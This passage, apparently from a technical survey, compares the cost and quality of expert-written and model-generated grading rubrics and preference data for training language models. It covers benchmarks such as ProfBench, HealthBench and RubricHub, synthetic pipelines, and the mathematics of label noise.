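Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to better notes. Many scored close to 100%, which left less difference between them to rank by and lowered the agreement between clinicians. They also credit better rubrics from the model, because its agreement with the clinicians rose slightly over the same period. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the notes changed but the criteria apparently didn't. The rise is better evidence that o3's criteria suited the newer notes than that the criteria improved.

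The task also suited the model, because the rubrics test whether a note faithfully records a conversation and the model had the transcript. RubricBench's requests often leave essential requirements unstated, and model-written rubrics did much worse than human ones there. Shah and colleagues warn that two rubrics can rank notes identically while stressing different clinical points. Their result shows that a two-cent rubric can replace a $29.50 one for judging how well notes record a known conversation, but not whether it could do so for medical advice.

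### Ten hours and more

Rubrics for professional reports cost far more to write. For *ProfBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 people from eight countries create 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Each task took its annotator 10 to 20 hours. The annotator thought of a job they might give a junior colleague, wrote 15 to 60 criteria with a justification for each, and graded reports by three language models against every criterion. Wang and colleagues did not allow anyone to use a language model at any stage. Reviewers approved each stage before the next began, and they marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point.

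An average ProfBench rubric has about 31 criteria, but its length does not explain the time spent. The clinicians spent about 3.5 minutes per criterion, whereas ProfBench's annotators spent 20 to 39. Much of the difference must come from inventing the task and grading the reports, which required more than 90 yes-or-no verdicts per task, each with a brief reason. The paper gives no separate times for inventing the task, writing the rubric and grading, so the rubric alone could have taken well under ten hours.

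Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an even larger effort in *ResearchRubrics*. They used more than 2,800 hours of human labour to build 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. That is about 28 hours per prompt and over an hour per criterion, though the total isn't broken down and may include the grading of 303 reports. One person drafted each prompt and rubric, a second revised them with the first until both approved, and a third made final adjustments. "Expert" here means someone with a strong science or engineering background, not a specialist in the topic. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, which sells annotation and so benefits from a high figure for careful human work.

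Two other sets suggest that ProfBench is not an outlier. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, 20 groups of six tasks took about 1,200 person-hours, including work on case files and reference answers. That is again ten hours per task, although the six tasks in a group share one rubric. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each question in turn, and each received $44.10 to $73.50 for the reference answer and rubric. Each question therefore cost $132 to $221 in pay, or $7 to $12 for each of its roughly 19 criteria, not far above the clinicians' $6.

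### How many there are

HealthBench is the largest expert set. Chen and colleagues report that it has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. The closest sets in number of prompts are *AdvancedIF* (2025), a Meta benchmark for general instruction following, and *PRBench*, which covers law and finance. Experts hired through a vendor wrote both the prompts and the rubrics for *AdvancedIF*. For *PRBench*, Scale AI recruited lawyers with a law degree, and finance professionals with a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. An independent expert who checked the finished *PRBench* criteria agreed with 93.9% of them.

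Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe a set of expert-written prompts and rubrics built for training, which is rarer. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert annotation. Surge's experts wrote 75 prompts for a public benchmark and another 1,000 for training. The team used about 900 of the training prompts to train a small model, with some success. One expert drafts the prompt and a reference answer, an expert then writes the rubric, a second expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disputes. The rubric's author also tests every criterion by grading an answer by hand and checking that the judge agrees, then editing the answer so that the verdict should change and checking that it does. Mehta and colleagues don't report how many hours any of these steps took.

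Among the newest sets is *LifeSearch* (2026), which has Chinese and English research tasks from everyday life and work.

| Set | Prompts | Criteria | Who wrote the rubrics | Hours or pay, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 262 physicians | – |
| *AdvancedIF* | over 1,600 | up to 20 per prompt | experts hired through a vendor | – |
| *PRBench* | 1,100 | 19,356 | 182 legal and finance professionals | – |
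| ComplexConstraints, by Mehta and colleagues | 75 public, 1,000 for training | 1,559 public; 10 to 40 per prompt | domain experts | – |
| Clinical study by Shah and colleagues | 823 | median of 5 per rubric | 20 clinicians | 919 hours |
| *LexRubric* | 649 | 12,337 | legal experts, three per prompt | $132 to $221 per prompt |
| *LifeSearch* | about 200 | 4,014 | experts who refined the tasks | – |
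| *FinEvo-Bench* | 120 | 20 shared rubrics | two domain experts per rubric | about 1,200 hours |
| ResearchRubrics, by Sharma and colleagues | 101 | 2,593 | three experts per prompt | over 2,800 hours |
| ProfBench, by Wang and colleagues | 80 | 2,448 | 38 professionals | 10 to 20 hours per prompt |

These sets add up to roughly 10,800 prompts, nearly half of them from HealthBench. The number of expert rubrics is higher, because Scale AI holds back part of PRBench, NVIDIA holds back half of ProfBench, and developers can buy rubrics from vendors without publishing them.

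None of the rubric sets from the second half of 2026 comes near HealthBench in size. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), on professional spreadsheets, has 70 tasks and 791 criteria. *OfficeTown* (2026), on office work, comes closest in number of criteria, with 32,274 across 1,051 candidate tasks. However, its 71 experts only reviewed the criteria, which is quicker than writing them, and the final benchmark kept only 406 tasks.

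### The price of 110,000 rubrics

The table shows how many hours it would take to write an expert rubric for every prompt in sets of three sizes, at three of the published rates. The smallest set has 1,000 prompts, the same as Surge AI's training set. The second has 20,000, about the size of the sets on which Gunjal and colleagues trained with model-written rubrics. The largest has 110,000, about ten times as many as in all the sets above.

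| Rate per rubric | 1,000 rubrics | 20,000 rubrics | 110,000 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical study, 17.7 minutes | 295 hours | 5,900 hours | about 32,000 hours |
| ProfBench, 10 to 20 hours | 10,000 to 20,000 hours | 200,000 to 400,000 hours | 1.1 to 2.2 million hours |
| ResearchRubrics, 28 hours | 28,000 hours | 560,000 hours | about 3.1 million hours |

At $29.50 each, 110,000 clinical rubrics would cost about $3.2 million. ProfBench does not publish its pay, but if it also paid $100 an hour, the same number of its rubrics would cost $110 million to $220 million. At LexRubric's pay, the same number would cost $15 million to $24 million.

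A developer who already has prompts and doesn't need graded answers would pay less than ProfBench's rate, while one who wants a second expert to check every rubric would pay more than the clinical rate. Even with these adjustments, premise 2 is wrong about short rubrics for existing material, because large developers can afford to have experts write a hundred thousand of them, but it is right about long rubrics for new professional tasks. Cost is a much weaker objection to a thousand rubrics of either kind, which would cost about $30,000 at the clinical rate and $1 million to $2 million at ProfBench's.

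Reusing criteria can reduce the higher figure. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial assistants, adapts a rubric for a job role to individual tasks. A task's rubric takes 60% to 70% of its criteria from the role rubric, which by the paper's estimate cuts construction time from about 4 hours to 35 minutes. For 110,000 rubrics, that would mean 64,000 hours instead of 440,000. But the saving depends on having many tasks from the same role, so a set built this way covers fewer kinds of work than its size suggests.

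### What the two-cent rubric leaves out

The $0.02 in the clinical study paid for a single request to one model. Nobody checked the result, and the model's rubrics did not have to pass the test that about half of the clinicians' rubrics failed. Methods that produce better rubrics use far more compute.

*Rubricon*, Handshake AI's automated pipeline, has a model write five draft rubrics for each prompt and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria from the other drafts, checks the rubric against the prompt, and looks for faults in answers written to get around the rubric or to satisfy it completely. Finally, it removes misleading criteria and repeats the adding and removing once.

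Choosing among the five drafts is itself costly. They have about 21 criteria each, or about 103 in total, and the pipeline tests each criterion three times on each of eight answers. That takes roughly 2,500 verdicts before the pipeline has added anything. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running a judge over ProfBench's public half, about 3,700 verdicts, at $0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B and $41.46 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those prices, 2,500 verdicts would cost between $0.34 and $28. This is only a rough guide, since the answers differ in length and the pipeline used another judge. But an elaborate synthetic rubric could plausibly cost ten times the clinical study's figure, and with an expensive judge it could cost almost as much as a clinician's.

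*Rubricon* also recommends that human experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. Handshake AI would profit from that advice, though the paper says review still takes much less time than writing rubrics from scratch. Even three minutes of expert review costs $5 per rubric at the clinical study's hourly rate, so the price of the model hardly matters.

Having a model elaborate expert criteria is another way to save labour, but in ResearchRubrics it reduced agreement between model judges and human graders. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite their experts' criteria with added qualifiers and examples, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Short examples in the expert criteria had raised agreement slightly. If the human verdicts were based on the original wording, some of the fall occurred because the rewritten criteria measured something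 else, which is still a fault in a rubric meant to preserve an expert's judgement.

### Limits that money does not remove

A large budget doesn't immediately increase the number of qualified people. The 20 clinicians averaged about nine hours a month each, presumably alongside other work. At that pace, writing 110,000 rubrics in five months would take about 700 clinicians, nearly three times as many as wrote HealthBench. For ProfBench, Wang and colleagues limited each annotator to five tasks to keep the prompts varied. Under that rule, 110,000 tasks would need at least 22,000 professionals. The researchers say people such as physicists with a doctorate and industry experience are difficult to recruit, even though the project often paid more per hour than full-time jobs in these fields.

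Reviewing a rubric takes about as much subject knowledge as writing one, so each additional author creates work for an equally scarce expert. Inexperienced authors may create more review work. ProfBench's reviewers found fault with two in five criteria, even though every annotator had passed a test of domain knowledge. In *OfficeTown*, the experts made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about one for every eight criteria they read. The builders then adapted the tasks and rubrics further without another round of human review, so the experts never approved some of the final wording. A project that keeps revising its rubrics during training would have the same problem.

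Coverage is also narrow. Most of the large professional sets concern medicine, law or finance, where the work is valuable and credentials are easy to check. ProfBench has only 20 tasks in each of its four fields, all text-only and in English. PRBench's questions concern 114 countries but are all written in English. A developer training a general assistant would need rubrics for trades, school subjects and languages that these sets barely cover, and would have to find and test a new group of experts for each.

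Rubrics also go out of date. About 40% of the criteria in *LifeSearch* name a particular figure, event or document, and some of these will change. Rubrics also become easier to satisfy as models improve. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks that were hard for the leading models of July 2025, and *AdvancedIF* kept only prompts on which a model had failed. In the clinical study, newer language models alone raised the median score from 83% to 95%, and at least a quarter of the notes then scored 100%. The rubrics could not reward further improvement on those notes, so clinicians would have had to write harder criteria.

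## How synthetic preference data and rubrics are produced at scale

Models can produce synthetic data in large numbers. Two pipelines from 2026 each produced more than 100,000 rubrics, about ten times the number of prompts in the published expert sets. Training with one of these collections raised a fairly small open model's HealthBench score above GPT-5's. Most pipelines still start from something people made, such as preference labels or users' prompts. A generator that omits a requirement tends to omit it throughout the set, so adding more of its rubrics does not correct the omission.

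### Preference pairs without annotators

In the basic method for producing synthetic preference data, a developer samples two answers to a prompt, has a model judge which is better, and discards pairs whose labels look unreliable, for instance because the verdict changes when the answers are shown in reverse order. No step needs a person, so the developer can make as many pairs as the prompts and computing budget allow.

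*UltraFeedback*, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known early dataset of this kind. Several language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Developers can create a preference pair by labeling the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

The Self-Taught Evaluator, which researchers at Meta described in the same year, creates labelled pairs by having a model write a similar but different prompt and answer it. If the original prompt asks for a vegetarian chilli and the new one asks for a beef chilli, the answer to the new prompt may be a good recipe, but it doesn't meet the original request. The developer therefore knows which answer is worse without asking a judge. The model then judges such pairs and is trained on the judgments that match the known verdict, and the cycle repeats.

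Newer pipelines mix several sources of labels. For science and medical prompts, *OpenRubrics* used small open models to write the answers and two trained reward models to rank them. One of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, was itself trained on preference data that people and models curated together. For prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit, a program checked the answers instead, and one that passed every check became the chosen answer. UltraFeedback is still used, both as a source for *OpenRubrics* and as one of four datasets on which *PReMISE* (2026) compares rubrics from different sources. The larger change is that developers now use models to write the criteria as well as to judge the answers.

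### From a label to a rubric

The *OpenRubrics* pipeline gives a language model the prompt, both answers and the preference label, and asks why the chosen answer is better. The model writes two types of criteria: hard rules, which restate what the user explicitly asked for, and principles, which describe more general qualities that the chosen answer has and the rejected one lacks.

In one example, a user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The rubric lists the paragraph limit as a hard rule and original expression as a principle. Two other reward models preferred an answer that broke the limit because they rated it more detailed or more vivid. The judge using the rubric checked the limit first and chose the other answer.

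The pipeline then gives a model the rubric and the two answers, asks it to pick one answer, and discards the rubric if the choice differs from the label. According to *CDRRM*, the resulting collection has about 35,600 examples.

*OpenRubrics* used the collection to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, one to write rubrics and the other to judge with them. In the paper's first version, the pair averaged 68.5% on reward-model benchmarks, 6.8 percentage points above the best competitor of similar size. A later version reports 70.1%, a gain of 8.4 points. Without this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.7% when it wrote a rubric and judged with it.

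The gain was smaller when the reward model was used to train a policy. The team used it to label pairs of answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs. This raised the model's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8 out of 100. The best of the other reward models raised it to 22.7.

*CDRRM* argues that direct prompting produces too many criteria. Most examples in the existing data have at least seven. After deleting criteria at random and retraining the reward model, *CDRRM* found that accuracy never fell more than 0.42 points below its original 95.65%. Some of the criteria were probably redundant, but the high accuracy also suggests that most of the test pairs were easy, and a judge may not need many criteria for easy pairs.

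The *CDRRM* pipeline adds a step before the rubric is written, in which a model describes each answer on the dimensions that matter for the prompt and must quote the passages that support each observation. A larger model then turns the differences between the answers into a short rubric, which must pass the same kind of label filter. The team trained a rubric generator on only 3,000 examples. Using that generator's rubrics, an untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for RM-R1, a trained reward model four times its size.

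A generator can also learn without example rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), by Lv, Zhou and colleagues, trains one with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a rubric for a research question and receives a reward when the rubric ranks two reports in the same order as people did. It receives further rewards for correct formatting and for quality as judged by another model. The method produced 75,251 criteria for 5,651 questions. As in the alternating method described earlier, people provide preferences between answers but do not write criteria.

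### Merging drafts and raising the standard

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a three-stage process to produce a rubric for each of about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction following, writing and chat.

1. A model reads the prompt, a reference answer and a set of rules for good rubrics, such as testing one requirement per criterion. The reference answer is there to stop the model writing vague criteria unrelated to real answers.
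2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write rubrics independently. A model merges them, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might gain a companion that asks whether the code handles an edge case efficiently.

Rubrics become too easy as models improve, and the last stage addresses this problem. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, meets only about 60% of the finished criteria by weight, so a policy has room to improve.

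Li, Zhao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B on the collection in two stages. They first had GPT-5.1 write six answers per prompt, used the rubrics to pick the best one, and trained Qwen3-14B to imitate about 30,000 of the selected answers. Next they used reinforcement learning with the rubrics as rewards.

| Model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before this training | 22.8 |
| After imitating GPT-5.1's selected answers | 44.4 |
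| After reinforcement learning with rubrics only | 66.2 |
| After both | 69.3 |
| Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen3-14B | 46.7 |
| GPT-5, as published at the time | 67.2 |

The score of 69.3 is partly due to GPT-5.1's answers, but the rubrics alone brought the policy within a point of GPT-5. GPT-5 still scored much higher on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science with known answers, with 85.7 against the trained policy's 58.5, so the two models are not equally capable. HealthBench rewards answers that cover the points physicians listed, and training on long, demanding rubrics evidently teaches a model to cover them.

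A second experiment better isolates the effect of the rubrics. Li, Zhao and colleagues took the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced their model-written rubrics with newly generated ones. Training on the same questions gave a HealthBench score of 47.7 with the old rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. In science, the equivalent replacement raised the score on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, from 76.7 to 82.5. Synthetic rubrics therefore vary greatly in quality, and two collections of the same size can have very different effects.

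Much of the improvement may come from a newer generator. When Li, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt their pipeline step by step, rubrics from a single simple request to GPT-5.1 gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. Guiding principles and reference answers raised this to 63.8, merging to 65.0, and the harder criteria to 66.2. The whole pipeline thus added 5.3 points over the single request, compared with a 14.4-point gap between the old and new rubrics in the other experiment. The choice of judge mattered about as much as the pipeline. With the final rubrics, scores ranged from 60.3 with a small judge to 66.4 with the largest.

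No price is available for the collection. At two cents per request, as in the clinical study, 110,000 rubrics would cost about $2,200, and drafts from several models would multiply that. Applying the rubrics adds to the cost. The medical prompts make up 27.1% of the set, or about 30,000. With eight answers per prompt and more than 30 criteria, one pass over them needs over seven million verdicts. Based on ProfBench's figures for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge used here, that many would cost roughly $1,000. This estimate is rough because the answers differ in length, but it is far below the $3.2 million that short expert rubrics for 110,000 prompts would cost.

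### Questions and rubrics from documents

RubricHub depends on existing prompts, and a developer who wants millions of rubrics may run out of good prompts. *ARES* (Li, Bao et al., 2026) used models to write the questions as well as the rubrics. The models worked from the kind of text that developers use for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text from the web.

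A model first discards documents that are poor or lack context. Another model labels each remaining document with its subject and up to three kinds of reader. A medical article might lead to one question from a doctor and another from a family caregiver. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then writes a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric in a single request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks that the question makes sense without the document, that the answer is faithful to it, and that the rubric covers the main requirements.

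The pipeline kept 71.6% of its output, leaving 101,847 questions with 1,108,163 criteria. It used only about 100 million tokens of source text, a small part of three public collections, so it is unlikely to run out of documents soon.

Li, Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these questions with four different rewards. Their evaluations included HealthBench and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format.

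| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade from a judge, without a rubric | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| A rubric for each question | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

Individual rubrics gave the best average score, mainly because of IFEval, but the worst score on HealthBench. The same model wrote the rubrics and the reference answers in a single request, yet the reference answers were a much better reward for health questions. Either the rubrics left out useful information that the answers contained, or the judge could not apply the rubrics well.

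Penalties may be part of the problem. About a quarter of the ARES criteria subtract points for mistakes or omissions, and in RubricHub's experiments such criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to judges being less accurate on negative criteria.

The weights can also be odd. In a medical example from ARES, an answer gains 10 points for identifying the herpes simplex virus and loses 10 for omitting the difference between arginine and lysine, two amino acids. The document presumably discussed the amino acids, but a clinician might consider that difference less important than the diagnosis.

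A general rubric avoids such overfitting to a document, but it fits individual prompts less well. *PReMISE* distinguishes rubrics with shallow criteria that apply to almost everything from those with specific criteria that rarely apply. Auto-Rubric is an example of the second type, with only 3% of its criteria relevant to an average prompt.

### Testing criteria on strong and weak answers

The Rubricon pipeline described earlier can do without preference labels because it assumes that a strong model usually answers better than a weak one. For each prompt, GPT-5.1 supplies five answers and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, supplies three. A judge checks each answer three times against every criterion c. The strong–weak edge of the criterion is

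e(c) = (1/|Y_s|) Σ v̄(c, y) − (1/|Y_w|) Σ v̄(c, y),

where the first sum runs over the strong model's answers Y_s, the second runs over the weak model's answers Y_w, and v̄(c, y) is the share of checks in which answer y met the criterion. Suppose the strong answers pass 12 of their 15 checks and the weak ones pass 3 of their 9. The edge is then 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, and the criterion separates the two models well. If every answer passes, the edge is 0.

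The pipeline uses the average edge to choose which draft to keep. It later removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, which weak answers meet more often than strong ones, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. For example, one draft criterion for the question about a friend who had eaten peanuts required the answer not to present over-the-counter medicine as adequate treatment, so an answer that gave no advice would have passed.

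To compare the finished rubrics with expert ones, *Rubricon* uses answers from eight other models. Both rubrics rank the eight answers, and Spearman's correlation measures how similar the rankings are:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. The average over four benchmarks was 0.43. Two rankings of eight answers have that correlation if, for example, one of them swaps first place with fifth, second with fourth, and sixth with eighth. Only the third and seventh answers keep their places.

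| Source of the rubrics | Average correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|
| *OpenRubrics* generator, from the prompt alone | 0.17 |
| Generator by Lv and colleagues, from the prompt alone | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1 as an agent with software tools | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.1, first draft | 0.36 |
| RRD, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones | 0.39 |
| Rubricon after two rounds | 0.43 |

The first two generators are much smaller models than GPT-5.1 and saw no example answers, so their low scores are not evidence that preference labels are a poor starting point. In Rubricon's first round, criteria drawn from deliberately bad answers helped most, raising the average from 0.362 to 0.388.

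Two experts would also rank answers differently, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target. *Rubricon* does not measure how much experts disagree. In the clinical study by Shah and colleagues, tau between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.57, and tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same rankings. Experts therefore probably agree with one another more than Rubricon agrees with them, though the clinical notes were a different task.

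Handshake AI also used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, then scored the model on 500 others with the physicians' criteria. The score rose from about 0.61 to 0.739, while the same training with RRD's rubrics raised it to 0.708. This is good evidence that synthetic rubrics can teach a policy to meet criteria that experts wrote. We can't tell how much better expert rubrics would have done, because the researchers trained on the physicians' rubrics only while choosing their settings and did not publish the score.

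### How synthetic the data are

Only one of these pipelines comes close to the "fully synthetic" data that Zhang and colleagues contrast with their own.

| Pipeline | Prompts with rubrics | Source of the prompts | Other human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenRubrics* | about 35,600 | existing datasets | preference labels for part of the data |
| Lv and colleagues | 5,651 | research questions | preference labels |
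| RubricHub | about 110,000 | existing datasets, including real conversations with chatbots | little |
| ARES | 101,847 | models | the source documents |
| Rubricon | 3,615 | existing benchmarks | expert answers or reasoning for 2,360 prompts |

In *OpenRubrics*, people labelled the pairs from HelpSteer3, GPT-4's grades determined the labels for the pairs from UltraFeedback, and reward models labelled the medical pairs. The human share of the labelling is therefore smallest in medicine, where expert judgement might matter most.

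Rubricon received human-written answers for HealthBench and experts' reasoning for PRBench. This help does not explain all of its success, because on ProfBench, where it had no such help, its correlation with the expert rubrics was 0.42, about the same as its overall average.

ARES needs no human prompts, answers, labels or criteria, but it relies on documents written mostly by people, and its rubrics can be only as sound as those documents. The human material already exists and can support many more rubrics than experts could write. But a developer in a field with few preference labels or reliable documents would find it harder to reach the same scale.

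### Errors that repeat across a set

A requirement that a model tends to overlook can be missing from every rubric in the set, whereas a human annotator's oversight affects only one. Pooling drafts helps only if they have different gaps. *Rubricon* tested this by combining all five of GPT-5.1's drafts, which raised the correlation with expert rubrics from 0.36 to 0.40. The drafts had therefore missed some different things, but most of the disagreement with experts remained even with five times as many criteria. Merging drafts from different models, as in RubricHub, should help more, but it won't add requirements that all the models overlook.

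The instructions given to a generator can also leave gaps in its rubrics. The *OpenRubrics* prompt excludes any criterion that mentions specific facts, names or events, to keep the principles general. A rubric for a medical question may then require accuracy without naming the drug that would be dangerous. This may be one reason the *OpenRubrics* generator has a correlation of only 0.12 with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench.

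In another example from the same paper, a user asks about capturing carbon dioxide from the air and wants a quotation from a recent article or study, with its date. The rubric has ten criteria, including the quotation, the date and a balanced analysis, but none for whether the source is genuine. A judge without web access could not have checked this anyway. A policy trained on such rubrics could earn the same reward for an invented quotation as for a real one.

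Filters catch fewer of these errors than one might expect, because a good judge often picks the preferred answer without help. *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* keep a rubric if a judge that uses it picks the preferred answer. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B judged 87% of ordinary pairs correctly without a rubric. If a useless rubric had no effect on its choices, that rubric would pass the filter 87% of the time.

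The filter can also reinforce the judge's biases. A judge that favours long answers will fail most often on pairs where the shorter answer is better. The filter then discards the rubrics for those pairs, even though those are the examples that could have corrected the bias.

Rubricon's edge has a similar weakness. GPT-5.1 writes both the rubrics and the strong answers, so a criterion that describes one of its habits will have a positive edge whether or not the habit is useful. If GPT-5.1 uses headings in every answer and Llama-3.1-8B uses them in a third of its answers, "uses headings" has an edge of 0.67, which is higher than the edge of the useful criterion in the earlier example.

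The judge that applies the rubrics during training adds its own errors, and its verdicts can differ widely from another judge's. *Rubricon* had three models grade the same answers from its trained policy against the same physicians' criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was also the judge in training, gave a score of 0.739, GPT-5 mini gave 0.675 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave 0.571. All three scored this policy higher than the one trained on RRD's rubrics, by 0.027 to 0.035. The ranking of the two synthetic methods is therefore more trustworthy than the scores, which vary about five times as much between judges as between methods.

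## When more examples make up for worse ones

Premise 4 is that training needs large numbers of examples. How many it needs depends on how many are wrong and whether the mistakes are random. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many examples, so a larger amount of cheap data can make up for them. But if every label comes from a judge with the same weakness, more labels only reinforce that weakness. One study compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets. Synthetic data did at least as well at every level up to $1,000, but at $13,000 human data beat the best synthetic result in two of six comparisons.

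### What a random mistake costs

Suppose an annotator picks the wrong answer in a pair with probability ε, whatever the pair. A developer wants the best of several reward models and can compare them only by how often they disagree with the labels. A model that is truly wrong on a share R of pairs disagrees with a label in two situations. Either the label is right and the model wrong, which has probability (1 − ε)R, or the label is wrong and the model right, which has probability ε(1 − R). Therefore

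disagreement = (1 − ε)R + ε(1 − R) = ε + (1 − 2ε)R.

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this result to Angluin and Laird (1988). As long as the share of wrong labels, ε, is below one half, the better model still has the lower expected disagreement with the labels, so the noise does not change the ranking. However, it multiplies the differences between models by 1 − 2ε. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a true difference of 4 percentage points between two models appears as 2.

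The sampling error of an average over n labels falls in proportion to 1/√n. To see a difference half as large equally clearly, the developer must halve the sampling error, which takes four times as many labels. In general it takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many, so

n noisy labels are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones.

Diochnos proves that a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)² is enough to choose a good model from any finite set. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) find the same tradeoff between label noise and number of examples for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy trained with their noise-corrected version of DPO falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters. This is the noise-free formula with n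 replaced by n(1 − 2ε)².

Suppose experts mislabel 5% of pairs and a model mislabels 25% (both rates are made up for illustration). An expert label is then worth (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81 clean labels and a synthetic one (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.25, so one expert label is worth about 3.2 synthetic ones. If the expert label costs 130 times as much, a dollar spent on synthetic labels buys about 40 times as much information (130/3.2) as a dollar spent on expert labels. Expert labels would be better value only if the model mislabeled more than about 46% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

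Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, and one trained after half of those labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, some of them right by luck, averaged 75.7%. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10% of pairs from a widely used Anthropic dataset, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

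However, accuracy can hide the damage done by wrong labels. Wu also measured the average gap between the reward model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. Swapping 16% of labels halved that gap for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. With half of the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, even though the score of the picked answer kept rising as the number of answers grew.

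### Mistakes that every label shares

The exchange rate assumes that a mistake is equally likely on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy labels in common preference datasets, whether people or models annotated them, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts get more of them. Even with uneven noise, a model can still learn the correct preference from enough data if most labels are right for every kind of pair. But if a bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, makes most labels wrong for some kinds of pair, adding more of those labels makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

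A simple formula shows the limit. Suppose a developer uses labels to estimate some quantity μ, such as how much an answer's length should count. Each label gives μ plus a shared bias b plus a random error that averages zero and has variance v. The average of n labels is μ + b plus a random part with variance v/n, so

expected squared error = b² + v/n.

Increasing n reduces only the second term. In another made-up example, let v be 1 for both sources, and let b be 0 for experts and 0.1 for a model. Expert labels cost $1.30 each and synthetic ones cost one cent. With $100, the developer can buy 76 expert labels, for an error of 0.0132, or 10,000 synthetic labels, for a lower error of 0.0101. With $200, the expert error halves to 0.0065, while the synthetic error stays just above 0.01. From about $130 upwards, no quantity of synthetic labels can match the error of the expert labels. Real experts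 have biases too, so their error would also level off, though perhaps at a lower value.

Wu found that swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. For the smaller model, swapping the small-gap labels reversed 40% of preferences, close to the 44% reversed by swapping half of all labels at random. Annotators and model judges are also least confident about pairs with small gaps. A synthetic dataset's overall error rate is therefore not very informative unless one knows which pairs the errors affect.

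Wu also recounts a case from UltraFeedback, the early synthetic dataset described above. A scoring bug distorted its ratings, and correcting them changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug months after the release by reading examples by hand. Generating more data would not have helped, because the same bug would have distorted the new ratings too.

The same limit applies when a developer expands a small human-labelled dataset with synthetic pairs. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) start from 1,000 human-labelled pairs and create new ones by slightly altering the numerical representations of the answers, without writing any text. They prove that the larger set gives a better reward model if the original set is large enough and the error from reconstructing the representations shrinks as the original set grows. The synthetic pairs reduce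 the variance, but the bias falls only if the developer collects more human-labelled pairs.

### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data by price instead of by number of examples. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then used DPO on the same pairs. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's output with a reference answer on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

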